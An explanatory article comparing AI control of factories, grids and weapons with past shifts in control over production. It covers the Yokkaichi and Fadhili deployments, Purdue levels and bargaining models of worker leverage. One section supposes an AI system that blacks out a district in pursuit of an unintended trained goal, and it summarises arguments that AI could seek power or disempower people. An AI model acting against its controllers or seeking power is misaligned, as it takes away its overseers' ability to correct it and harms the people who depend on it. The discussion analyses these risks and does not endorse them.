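# AI Control of Industry and Security Compared with Past Transfers of Control over Production

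## What does it mean to control production or security?

AI control of industry and security is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to run physical production, such as factories, power grids and ports, and to do the work of soldiers, police and guards. Some writers argue that handing over this work would shift political power, much as earlier changes in who ran production did. The historical cases relevant to their argument are the struggles between workers and managers over the shop floor, the move from coal to oil, the relations between landowners and industrialists, and rulers' dependence on their soldiers. Comparing such different cases requires a fixed definition of "control", because people use the word for several powers that are often held by different people or groups.

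### Four powers over a power station

Control of a process consists of four powers, which are owning it, directing it, operating it and stopping it. The owner holds the legal title and takes the profit. Directing the process means deciding what it produces, how much and when, and operating it means doing the work that carries out those decisions. A blacksmith with his own forge has all four powers, while large enterprises divide them among different groups. A transfer of control is a lasting move of one or more of these powers from one group to another. Miners who halt a mine for a week use the power to stop it, but the strike transfers no control unless they gain a lasting say in how the mine is run.

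The company that owns a power station need not run it, even if the station is a conventional one that burns gas to raise steam and has a human crew. The *Functional Model FAQ* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grid, says an owner can arrange for a separate operator to run its generators. Managers decide how much the station should produce, but they share control with an outsider, the transmission operator, which runs the high-voltage network. NERC's *Standard TOP-001-3* requires whoever operates a generator to follow the transmission operator's instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A later version of the standard keeps this duty, according to *Enforcement Explained*, a guide from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional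 bodies that monitor compliance.

The crew of a power station can lawfully refuse an instruction only on a few technical grounds, which don't include a wage dispute. But because they operate the controls, they can shut down a turbine whether or not the rules allow it. The right to stop a process and the practical ability to stop it can therefore belong to different people, and the ability often matters more politically.

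### Where the machines already are

Even in this station, the crew works through operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment, rather than turning every valve by hand. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the basic unit of such equipment, the control loop. A sensor measures something, such as steam temperature. A controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a fuel valve. The valve moves, the temperature changes, and the sensor takes a new reading. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. In a closed loop like this one, the output feeds back into the input without human help. An open loop follows established settings, and in manual mode people control the system completely.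 Operating a modern station therefore already means choosing set points, watching screens and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Engineers sort the equipment with the Purdue model, which ranks devices and networks by their distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) matches each level with uses of AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with other American agencies and agencies from six allied countries. The temperature reading can illustrate the levels.

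- Level 0 holds the field devices: the thermometer in the steam pipe and the valve on the fuel line. They supply the data on which engineers train AI models.
- Level 1 holds the local controllers, such as the small industrial computer that compares the reading with the set point. Some modern ones run a lightweight model that spots anomalies or balances loads. SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, notes that newer systems often combine this level with the field devices.
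- Level 2 supervises a single process. In the station this is the control-room screen for one boiler, where a model may warn the crew of early signs of a fault.
- Level 3 supervises the whole site. An example is the historian, a database of readings from all the boilers and turbines, from which a model can predict when a part will need maintenance.
- Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where the company plans its fuel purchases and compares one station with another. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, typically work at these levels, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

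The levels of the Purdue model show where an AI system sits in the plant, not how much power it has or which of the four powers it has taken over. A model at Level 1 that only flags odd readings controls nothing, even though it is right beside the valve. A planning system on the business network never operates a valve, but it does much of the directing if managers pass its production targets straight down to the plant.

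### Advisory and active control

An advisory system makes recommendations for a person to act on, while an active one changes the process itself. CISA and its partners make nearly the same distinction between "passive" systems, whose recommendations engineers can put through their usual procedure for approving changes, and active systems, which influence control directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 uses a finer scale, from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 4 (full autonomy). At Level 1, AI helps with matters that do not affect the plant's safety or control. At Level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets each one and carries it out. Active control begins at Level 3, where the algorithm makes decisions and conducts operations while a person supervises. At Level 4, it needs no human intervention or oversight.

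The NRC also separates automation from autonomy, which explains how AI control differs from the machine control that power stations have used for decades. An automatic system follows rules that engineers wrote beforehand. A reactor's protection system, for example, trips when a measurement passes a set limit, so the engineer who wrote that rule has in effect decided in advance. An autonomous system instead uses an algorithm trained on data about the plant, and that training determines both when the system acts and what it does. Nobody has written the rule down, so part of the directing passes to whoever trains and updates the system.

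The table gives the four powers under three arrangements. The supplier is the company that makes, hosts or updates the AI system.

| Power | Human crew | Advisory AI | AI in active control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning | The power company | The power company, though the supplier may own the model | The power company, though the supplier may own the model that runs the plant |
| Directing | Managers and the transmission operator | The same people, working partly from the system's forecasts | The same people set targets; the supplier shapes how the system meets them |
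| Operating | The crew, with automatic control loops | The crew, with control loops and recommendations | The AI system, with or without a crew watching |
| Stopping | The crew and a separate safety system | The crew and the safety system | The safety system, the crew if it keeps a working switch, and perhaps the supplier |

Only operating changes hands outright. The station keeps the same owner, which is one reason such a transfer can go largely unnoticed. The last row is the hardest to fill in. Hazardous plants often have a safety system that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. NIST describes the traditional design as physically separate from the ordinary controls, although some newer designs join the two. US nuclear rules go further. Under the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a reactor may vary its output with the grid's demand if an on-site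 automatic protection system, automated control system or licensed human operator can immediately refuse a demand that might endanger the plant.

An operator, an automatic protection system and a stop button may well be interchangeable for safety, but they differ politically. A protection system shuts a station down in response to temperature or pressure, while an operator can also refuse to work because the order is unjust or the pay is bad. A stop button also gives a crew less leverage if they no longer operate the station themselves. If the crew of a hand-run station walks out, nobody can restart it without them or people with the same skills, whereas an AI-run station that its crew has stopped stays off only until someone else turns it on again.

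Two complications blur the line between advising and acting. Operators who accept every recommendation from an advisory system are in control in name only, and CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the manual skills they would need when it fails. An active system can have a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. But when a control loop cycles in milliseconds, a person can approve only a plan or a range of set points, and the system chooses the individual actions.

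### Infrastructure and armed force

Who can stop production matters more for critical infrastructure than for a single bakery. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport and communications whose failure would harm a whole society. The usual American definition dates from a 2001 statute and covers systems and assets so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The White House's *Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), a presidential memorandum, kept almost the same words. Federal policy recognises sixteen sectors, from dams to financial services, and private companies own and operate much of the infrastructure in them.

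Officials have found the definition hard to apply to single assets. The federal database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, by which time it included petting zoos and water parks. A later approach is to assess whether a function, such as supplying electricity, continues when some of the plants fail. This approach is better for judging who has power over others. If neighbouring stations can replace a power station's output within minutes, the people who can stop that station have little power over anyone. In a region without spare capacity, the same station is a chokepoint, a place where a few people can halt the whole flow. A chokepoint may also be somewhere unexpected. In an example from NIST, a failed microwave link leaves a transmission network's controllers unable to monitor their equipment. A large generator goes offline as a result, and the blackout spreads to refineries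 and water treatment.

Security processes are armed force, policing, guarding and the cyber defence of infrastructure. Some of them already run on operational technology. At a locked door, a reader scans a badge, and a controller checks the data against a server that holds everyone's access rights, then opens the lock or keeps it shut. The server may be in the building or in a cloud service elsewhere. The four powers apply here too. Someone owns the building, a security manager directs by setting the access rights, the controller does what a guard used to do, and somebody can override the lock. In an army, the state owns the weapons, commanders direct, and soldiers operate and can stop the process by refusing to fire. Security differs from other production because an army or police force produces coercion itself, whereas a power station gives whoever controls it a hold over other people only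 indirectly, through the electricity it makes.

### Power to and power over

Political theorists describe this as the difference between "power to", the capacity to do something, and "power over", the capacity to get others to do things. *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the first idea to Thomas Hobbes, who defined power as a person's present means to some future good. For the second, it gives the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 formula: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Theorists disagree about how the two are related. Some treat power over as one kind of power to, namely the capacity to impose one's will. Hanna Pitkin held that they are entirely different concepts, and Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that they are two aspects of a single concept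 of social power. Whoever is right, the comparison between AI and history needs only the observation that one can grow while the other shrinks. An AI system that gets more electricity out of the same fuel adds to a society's power to do things, but it may also take away the crew's power over the company.

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), applies the pair to AI. He calls illegitimate power over people "domination" and the loss of people's capacity to build a flourishing life "incapacitation". A third term, "disenfranchisement", is when humans as a species lose their influence over the course of civilisation. Power over someone need not be harmful. A basketball coach who sets the training with the team's consent does not disempower the players. Such power can also exist without anyone using it. A supplier able to switch off a country's power stations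 has power over that country even if it never does so.

### Three dangers that are easy to confuse

Suppose an AI system in active control of a city's grid cuts off one district. The system may have failed. One likely cause, according to CISA, is model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the equipment changes and new data stop resembling its training data. Or the system may have worked correctly, following the orders of an official who wanted to punish the district for a protest. Or it may have acted against everyone in charge of it, because the blackout served a goal that its training had produced but nobody had intended.

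The residents lose power in each case, but the remedies differ and can conflict. Testing and manual backup protect against failure but not against the official, who benefits from a reliable grid. Making the AI system obey its controllers guards against its acting on its own, but it also removes the engineer who might have refused the official's order. An argument that establishes one of these dangers therefore doesn't establish the others, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the rest.

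The evidence for them also differs in kind. Failure and abuse are familiar from older technology. The case for AI systems seizing power themselves is more speculative, and Bales presents it that way. The argument is that some systems will pursue goals, and that money and other forms of power help with almost any goal, so such systems may seek a great deal of power. He assumes this to ask what would follow, though his own guess is that AI will not seek power insatiably. He also mentions that people could be disempowered without a malfunction or a malicious actor, if AI spreads into so many activities that they can no longer understand the world well enough to shape it.

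### Four questions for each case

The same four questions can be put to a nineteenth-century coal mine and to a power station under AI control.

1. Which of the four powers moved: owning, directing, operating or stopping?
2. Who gained by the move, and who lost?
3. What made it move? A new machine may have done it, but so may a law, a change in prices or an armed force.
4. How long did it take to reverse the move, or to offset it?

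The last question has two parts because a group that never regains what it lost may still make up for it elsewhere. Workers who no longer set the pace of a machine can win a union contract or the vote, which makes the loss matter less over time. Time also matters for AI because industrial control systems are replaced slowly. NIST gives the working life of operational technology as 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office computers, and notes that a single vendor usually provides support. A utility that regrets its choice of control system may have to keep it for a decade.

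## How much do AI systems already run?

As of late 2026, AI systems directly control some industrial processes, but the documented cases cover only parts of plants. One of the best documented is a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where an AI system has controlled two valves since 2022. Elsewhere, AI systems often only recommend actions or set targets for conventional controllers.

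### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. The plant belonged to the Japanese company JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. They adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 trade-press article that the system's supplier sponsored.

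Conventional automation had failed here. The standard method, PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, sets a valve by adding three quantities, each multiplied by a constant that engineers choose: the current gap between the reading and the set point, the sum of past gaps, and the speed at which the gap is changing. This works well when one valve serves one target. In Yokkaichi, rain or snow could suddenly upset the column, and keeping its level steady could conflict with saving steam. Advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and adjusts the PID set points to match, had not solved the problem either.

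Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, proposed reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Trial and error on a real column would be dangerous, so engineers trained the program on a simulator of the plant. According to Yokogawa (2022), they then compared its choices with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. Next they fed it live data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions satisfied them. For six months the program only gave advice, and operators manually entered the valve settings they accepted.

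After that the engineers closed the loop, which now works like this:

1. The plant's control system monitors the liquid level along with temperatures, pressures and flows.
2. The AI model calculates how far to open each valve. It aims to keep the level within 5% of its target while using as much waste heat as possible.
3. Rules that engineers wrote in advance limit what the model may do.
4. The valves move. The ordinary control system keeps its alarms and its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold.
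5. The column responds, and new readings start the next cycle.

Operators can stop the AI and go back to conventional control, but during the first long trial some were unsure whether they were allowed to. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an interview with the production team, one member remembers several operators phoning him to ask "if it was OK to stop the AI". They were nervous because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of.

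That trial ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or a batch of substandard product. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had officially adopted the system, and by 2026 it had been running for more than four years, apart from regular shutdowns. The company says the system uses about 40% less steam than manual control. This figure comes from the supplier and its customer, who both benefit if the system looks successful. The system's long use is better evidence, because the plant could have returned to manual control at any time.

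The transfer was small when measured against the four powers. ENEOS Materials owns the column and decides what it makes, and its operators kept their switch. The AI system took over only the operation of two valves, but those valves were among the few parts of a highly automated process that still needed an experienced person day and night.

### From one column to a standard product

A later deployment, at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, involves a more important process. Several coordinated AI agents there directly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas (Yokogawa, 2025). The unit washes the gas with amine, a chemical that absorbs the impurities, and uses steam to clean the amine for reuse. Aramco, the oil company that runs the plant, handed over one section after another in three phases, until the agents controlled the core of the process. In early results, the process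 used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. The companies announced these numbers while the detailed evaluation was still under way.

Fadhili is more relevant than Yokkaichi to the question of political power because gas supply is critical infrastructure, and a gas plant can't send gas to customers until it has removed the acid gases. A rubber maker that loses a butadiene column loses money. The agents run only one unit of the Fadhili plant, however, and Yokogawa connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions would still apply.

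Until recently, each such installation was a separate engineering project. In November 2026 Yokogawa made AI functions a standard part of its main control system, according to its Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote for a French news site, reports that the AI now runs as a block inside the field controller, at Level 1 of the Purdue model, and that operators watch it on their usual screens as they would a PID loop. The article also describes a second, advisory function that estimates product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and shows how much each reading contributed to the estimate.

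Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 of these control systems in over 100 countries since 1975, by the same account. That total does not show how many use AI to move a valve. To do so, a plant must have the new version, train a model on a simulator and evaluate it before use. In the company's 2021 survey of 534 decision makers at 390 manufacturing companies, 42% expected AI in process optimisation to have a significant effect on industrial autonomy within three years. Treating either figure as an adoption rate would overstate how far AI control has spread.

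### Cooling, electricity and factories without staff

Data-centre cooling also moved from AI recommendations to direct AI control. In 2016, Google's system began recommending actions that operators carried out by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators found this too laborious and asked whether they could have the savings without the work. In the next version, thousands of sensors supply a snapshot of the cooling system every five minutes, and neural networks in the cloud predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The software discards any action in which it has low confidence, then picks the ones that use the least energy within safety limits. The data centre's local control system checks these instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

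At both Google and Yokkaichi, the people doing the work wanted to hand it over. The Yokkaichi team says everyone there had wanted to automate the valves, which had been a heavy workload.

The savings vary widely. Gamble and Gao report that Google's cooling became about 12% more efficient at launch and about 30% more efficient after nine months. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a separate Google result of a 17.9% cost reduction, as well as energy savings of 14 to 21% from reinforcement learning in a working data centre. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) reports savings of only 5.5% at part load and 3% at full load at a tropical site, and describes reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still at an early stage. Much of the research also does not extend to working plants. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization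 in Data Centers* (2026), researchers rarely connect the accuracy of their predictions to actual energy savings.

Commercial buildings are harder to cool because demand shifts as people come and go. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments in two such buildings with the equipment company Trane Technologies. The AI system chose the set points, and the existing controllers did the rest. The survey does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that it is. The distinction matters little for the question of control, because either way software trained on data decides what the cooling plant does.

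The electricity industry has long used rule-based automation, and some of its newer AI products are clearly advisory. In July 2026 the American company Emerson added AI agents to Ovation, its control system for power and water plants. Emerson says the agents help operators resolve problems faster, according to Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026). Some suppliers' devices also include models that predict the grid's frequency.

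The table shows the level at which each system operates and who can overrule it. The levels are approximate because they depend on where a site installs the software.

| Case | Advises or acts | Purdue level | Who or what can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | Acts: sets two valves | Level 2, with commands that reach the valves at Level 0 | Operators; interlocks and other safety systems |
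| Fadhili gas plant | Acts: controls one unit | Level 2 | Operators; existing safety functions |
| Google cooling | Acts: chooses new settings every five minutes | In the cloud, above the site's own controls | Operators; the local control system |
| Trane experiments | Acts: chooses set points | Level 2 | The building's existing control rules, when the AI finds no safe action |
| Emerson's agents | Advises | Level 2 or 3 | Operators, who decide whether to act |

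Factories with hardly any staff on the floor existed before today's AI. Since 2001, the Japanese robot maker Fanuc has run a "lights-out" factory where robots build other robots. Such a plant can run on fixed programs, without any machine making its own decisions, as long as every part arrives in the expected place. An empty factory floor is therefore poor evidence of AI control.

### Robots that handle unfamiliar parts

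General-purpose robots would extend automation to work that fixed programs handle badly, such as picking up parts that lie at odd angles. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which the company's models controlled a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

At a 96% success rate, a robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift would make about 40 mistakes that someone or something has to deal with. How much they disrupt production depends on whether a mistake means a second try or a stopped line. To replace a worker, the robot would also have to recover from its own errors and keep pace with the line for months at a competitive price. A proof of concept on one kind of task doesn't show how disruptive the mistakes would be or whether the robot could meet these requirements.

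Language models not built for robotics can now control robots too, though less reliably. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026). The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is a striking sign of how general these models have become, but a simulated robot doesn't have to deal with worn joints, greasy parts or people walking into its path. A production line could not use a machine that fails four times in ten, even if it performed just as well outside the simulation.

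### Weapons, targeting and cyber defence

Weapons that fire without a person's approval also predate modern AI. The Phalanx gun on American warships, in service since about 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to respond. Like a reactor's protection system, it follows criteria that people set beforehand. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is less strict than requiring a person to approve every shot.

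The war in Ukraine has drawn wide attention to a more limited kind of autonomy. A pilot usually flies an attack drone by radio and picks the target. On some drones, software then locks onto the target the pilot chose and steers the last stretch, so jamming the radio no longer stops the attack. Once the radio link breaks, nobody can call the drone back.

Targeting software is generally less directly involved in firing than autonomous weapons are. Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to the US military, combines images and other data and marks possible targets for staff to review. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version. Such a system is formally advisory, but its suggestions help determine which targets an officer considers.

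In cyber defence, AI can spot intruders by analysing data from office and plant networks together. CISA's guidance on operational technology, written with the Australian cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), lists this among the uses at Levels 4 and 5, along with autonomous defence of both kinds of network. The list mixes established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how many operators have installed such systems. A program that only raises an alert is advisory, but one that cuts off a suspicious device by itself can stop part of a plant if that device runs a pump.

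### What slows adoption

Google's five-minute cycle suits a cooling plant, where temperatures change slowly, but cloud-based AI is too slow for control loops that must respond in milliseconds. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may miss the strict deadlines of industrial equipment, and that this matters more when the system takes part in control. Partly for this reason, they advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop. They also advise against using language models for safety decisions.

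Old equipment is another obstacle, because many plants rely on machines that lack standard data formats and the computing power to run a model. The engineering takes time even in a modern plant. The Yokkaichi project, which involved two valves, lasted a year and a half, from August 2020 to February 2022. Later projects can reuse some of that experience, but each process needs its own simulator or something equally good to train on.

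Plants also have little reason to replace controls that work. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 users' conference that his company had left successful PID loops alone and looked for a task that still needed frequent attention from operators. This approach keeps the number of AI-controlled loops small, but it applies AI to the tasks that most need skilled people, so counting loops would understate AI's effect on a crew.

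AI systems are difficult to certify because an inspector may be unable to trace why a trained model acted as it did. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing. The European Union's AI Act classes safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply as high-risk, but not those in chemicals or refining. Le Fil IA reports that under an amendment from July 2026, a system that only optimises or automates a process does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The high-risk rules for infrastructure apply from December 2027. Each site's own risk analysis will determine whether they cover an AI block that moves a valve, so two plants could install the same software under different legal duties.

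Liability is unsettled because several parties shape what the system does. In the Yokkaichi trial, JSR supplied the plant data, set the problem and judged whether the system was safe, while Yokogawa built and maintained the AI. If a bad valve setting had caused an accident, each company could have blamed the other's work. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to settle the roles of data owners, model developers and users in advance, to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident. An owner who can't get a supplier to accept a share of the risk has a good reason to have the AI only recommend actions, since an operator who approves each one is at least a familiar person to hold responsible.

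## Why might replacing human operators concentrate power?

Replacing human operators might concentrate power because nobody can run a state or a large company alone. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and the owner of a plant needs people to run it. Several writers argue that this need has protected ordinary people, and that AI could end it. Their versions differ, but they share a chain of reasoning:

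1. People in power depend on the cooperation of many others.
2. This dependence gives the others leverage, the power a group has because somebody loses something when it stops cooperating.
3. AI systems that do the same work reduce the dependence, and with it the leverage.
4. A few people or companies control those AI systems.
5. Power therefore moves from the many to the few.

Operators lose power if AI makes them dispensable, but that power becomes concentrated only if a few people control the AI systems. If every town owned the system that ran its electricity supply, for example, the operators would lose their leverage, but the townspeople might gain it.

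### Where the argument comes from

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, boycotting and striking, and partly because these systems can't work without human labour and thought. A state has a reason to build schools if it needs skilled workers, and to grant rights if it needs willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence on humans matters more than people realise, because no society has ever been without it.

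Replacing human operators might concentrate power by making states less dependent on their citizens. If AI systems produce most of the output, tax revenue no longer depends on a healthy and educated population. If machines do the policing and fighting, there are no police officers or soldiers who can refuse an order. If software drafts and applies the law, officials have less room for judgment. Competition could bring this about even if nobody plans it and no AI goes rogue, because companies that insist on human oversight lose business to rivals that don't, and states face the same pressure from other states.

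Kulveit and his co-authors think that much of the power could pass to AI systems themselves rather than to a human elite. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect human winners, at least for a while. They argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power, through votes or revolt. AI that replaces labour would remove the financial reason. They compare the result to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxing its people's work. Oil income does not depend on good schools, so rulers who rely on it have little financial reason to build them.

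They also suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies to tell when the curse is setting in. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue among members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They argue that a government that drew similar shares from AI companies would face similar incentives.

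In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that a handful of companies already control the data, computing power and expertise behind AI. It adds that automated decisions in banking, hiring and criminal justice give the organisations that use them more power over the people they assess. On this view, AI can concentrate power even where it works badly. The argument doesn't depend on AI replacing anyone, so evidence for it doesn't show that replacing human workers shifts power.

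### The arithmetic of leverage

In a simple bargaining model, a machine can weaken staff even if no one changes a law or a contract. Let V be what an owner gets when a group cooperates, and W what the owner gets when it doesn't. The owner will concede at most V − W to the group, since conceding more would leave the owner worse off than going without its cooperation. A machine that raises W without raising V as much lowers that limit.

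A hypothetical plant produces output worth 100 a day. During a strike, managers can keep one small line running, worth 10 a day, so the owner would concede up to 90 a day to end it. The owner then installs an AI system that runs most of the plant and needs people only for repairs and odd jobs. Normal output stays at 100, but the plant can now produce 80 during a strike, so the most the staff can win falls to 20 a day.

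Now suppose that the supplier can switch the system off, and that the crew is so out of practice that it could make only 30 a day by hand. If the supplier withdraws, the owner loses 70 a day, so the supplier has the same leverage that the staff lost.

| Who stops cooperating | V | W | Most they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before AI | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Staff, with AI running the plant | 100 | 80 | 20 |
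| Supplier, by switching the AI off | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The two amounts match only because output without the supplier is set at 30. A crew that had kept its skills and could make 90 by hand would cut the supplier's leverage to 10. A rival supplier whose system could take over at once and make 95 would cut it to 5. In either case, the staff would not regain their 70, and the owner would keep most of it.

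V − W is a ceiling on the staff's wage, and the actual wage depends on what they could do instead. Suppose they could earn a total of 30 a day elsewhere, and the two sides split any gain from agreement equally. Before AI, the owner would make 10 and the staff 30 if they parted, a total of 40, compared with 100 if they agreed. The staff therefore receive 30 plus half of the 60 gain, for a total of 60. With AI, the owner would make 80 without the staff, so the total if they part rises to 110, more than the 100 the plant makes with all its staff. No wage suits both sides, so the owner lets the staff go or keeps a much smaller crew.

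Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a firm that cuts its workforce and reorganises itself around AI, after which the AI company raises its prices and takes much of the profit. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Carvalho adds that AI suppliers could in effect go on strike, harming a disfavoured firm or a foreign country by denying it access.

A supplier's ability to cut off a plant's AI depends partly on how the AI is installed. The supplier can shut off a cloud service in moments, but a model installed in the plant's own controller may keep working without its maker's permission, though the owner would lose updates and support. Changing suppliers is also slow, because plants keep their control systems for a long time.

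Bargaining power also depends on who has the know-how. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because much useful knowledge is local and hard to pass on. They model a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. Each party's share of the proceeds is its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. A manager who owns her café and knows the neighbourhood's tastes could carry on without the chain, which raises her share and gives her a reason to keep learning. In the model, it is better for her to own the café as long as only she has that knowledge.

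AI can turn such knowledge into data that headquarters can own, and the balance then depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort. The second, α, is the fraction of that value, before any coordination gain, that she could realise on her own. Under local ownership, the parts of her incentive that differ between the two arrangements come to 1/6 + α/2. Under central ownership they come to λ/6, because she has no café to fall back on but gains from the coordination. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to:

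λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns everything, so central ownership is more productive whenever this condition is met. If a manager could realise a fifth of the value on her own, coordination would have to raise the value by more than 60%, but any gain would be enough if she could realise none.

The model concerns efficiency, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn separately that economic centralisation can lead to political centralisation. The model also fits fairly well with what happened at the Yokkaichi chemical plant, where veteran operators judged the program that later took over their valves, and some of the skill needed to run the column is now in software.

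### Useful people without leverage

The bargaining model assumes that a group can stop cooperating. Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, uses horses as an extreme example of workers that can't. Horses had no social power even when farms and cities could not have managed without them. Their number in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as engines replaced them.

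The same was true of serfs and enslaved workers. A plantation or manor was worth little without its workforce, yet the workers got almost none of the value they added, because law and violence kept them at work. In the invented plant, suppose guards can force nine out of ten strikers back to their posts. The owner then gets 91 a day during a strike instead of 10, and needs to concede only 9. Force and automation both weaken workers by raising W, the amount an owner can get without their consent.

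The Black Death is the usual historical test of whether workers gain freedom when their labour is needed more. The plague killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, which made the surviving workers harder to replace. English landowners tried to hold wages at their old level through the Statute of Labourers of 1351, but over the following generations wages rose and serfdom declined across much of western Europe. East of the Elbe, landowners eventually bound peasants more tightly to the land. The historian Robert Brenner argued in the 1970s that a fall in population could not by itself explain these opposite outcomes, and that they depended on how strong peasant communities were relative to their lords.

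The comparison is imperfect because serfdom in eastern Europe hardened mostly from the late fifteenth century onwards, when a growing grain trade gave lords another reason to want tied labour. It still shows that being needed is not enough to give workers leverage. Being needed helps people who can refuse to work, act together and survive the retaliation. Coal miners, a famous modern example, also needed more than a scarce product to gain leverage.

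Workers can also lose power without being replaced by machines. The pay of American men without college degrees has stagnated since the late 1970s, and Turchin cites economists who attribute such trends more to weaker bargaining rights and labour standards than to supply and demand. A later fall in workers' power would therefore not prove that AI caused it.

### What AI leaves for people to do

Even a highly automated plant needs some people, and each of them may be harder to replace than an operator was. Suppose the invented plant employed 100 people before AI and needs four specialists afterwards. The most that workers could win would rise from 0.9 a day each (90 split among 100) to 5 each (20 split among four). Four people can also agree on a strike more easily than a hundred can.

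This weakens the claim that AI removes leverage, but it gives little support to the claim that power stays dispersed. The owner can satisfy four specialists with high salaries, and their gains need not help anyone else. A strike by a large workforce has wider political effects, partly because so many households share its demands. If the specialists work for the supplier, their scarcity strengthens the supplier.

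How long people stay necessary depends on the kind of task. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. It is easy to check whether the liquid in a column has stayed at a steady level, but much harder to check an explanation of a plant failure that nobody has seen before. If the gap persists, operators will lose the routine part of their work first and keep the part that matters in an emergency, provided they still get enough practice to do it.

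Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that the machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may compete in nearly every kind of mental work at once, so displaced workers would have no other work to move to. They note that labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, as a sign of how much the economy still relies on people.

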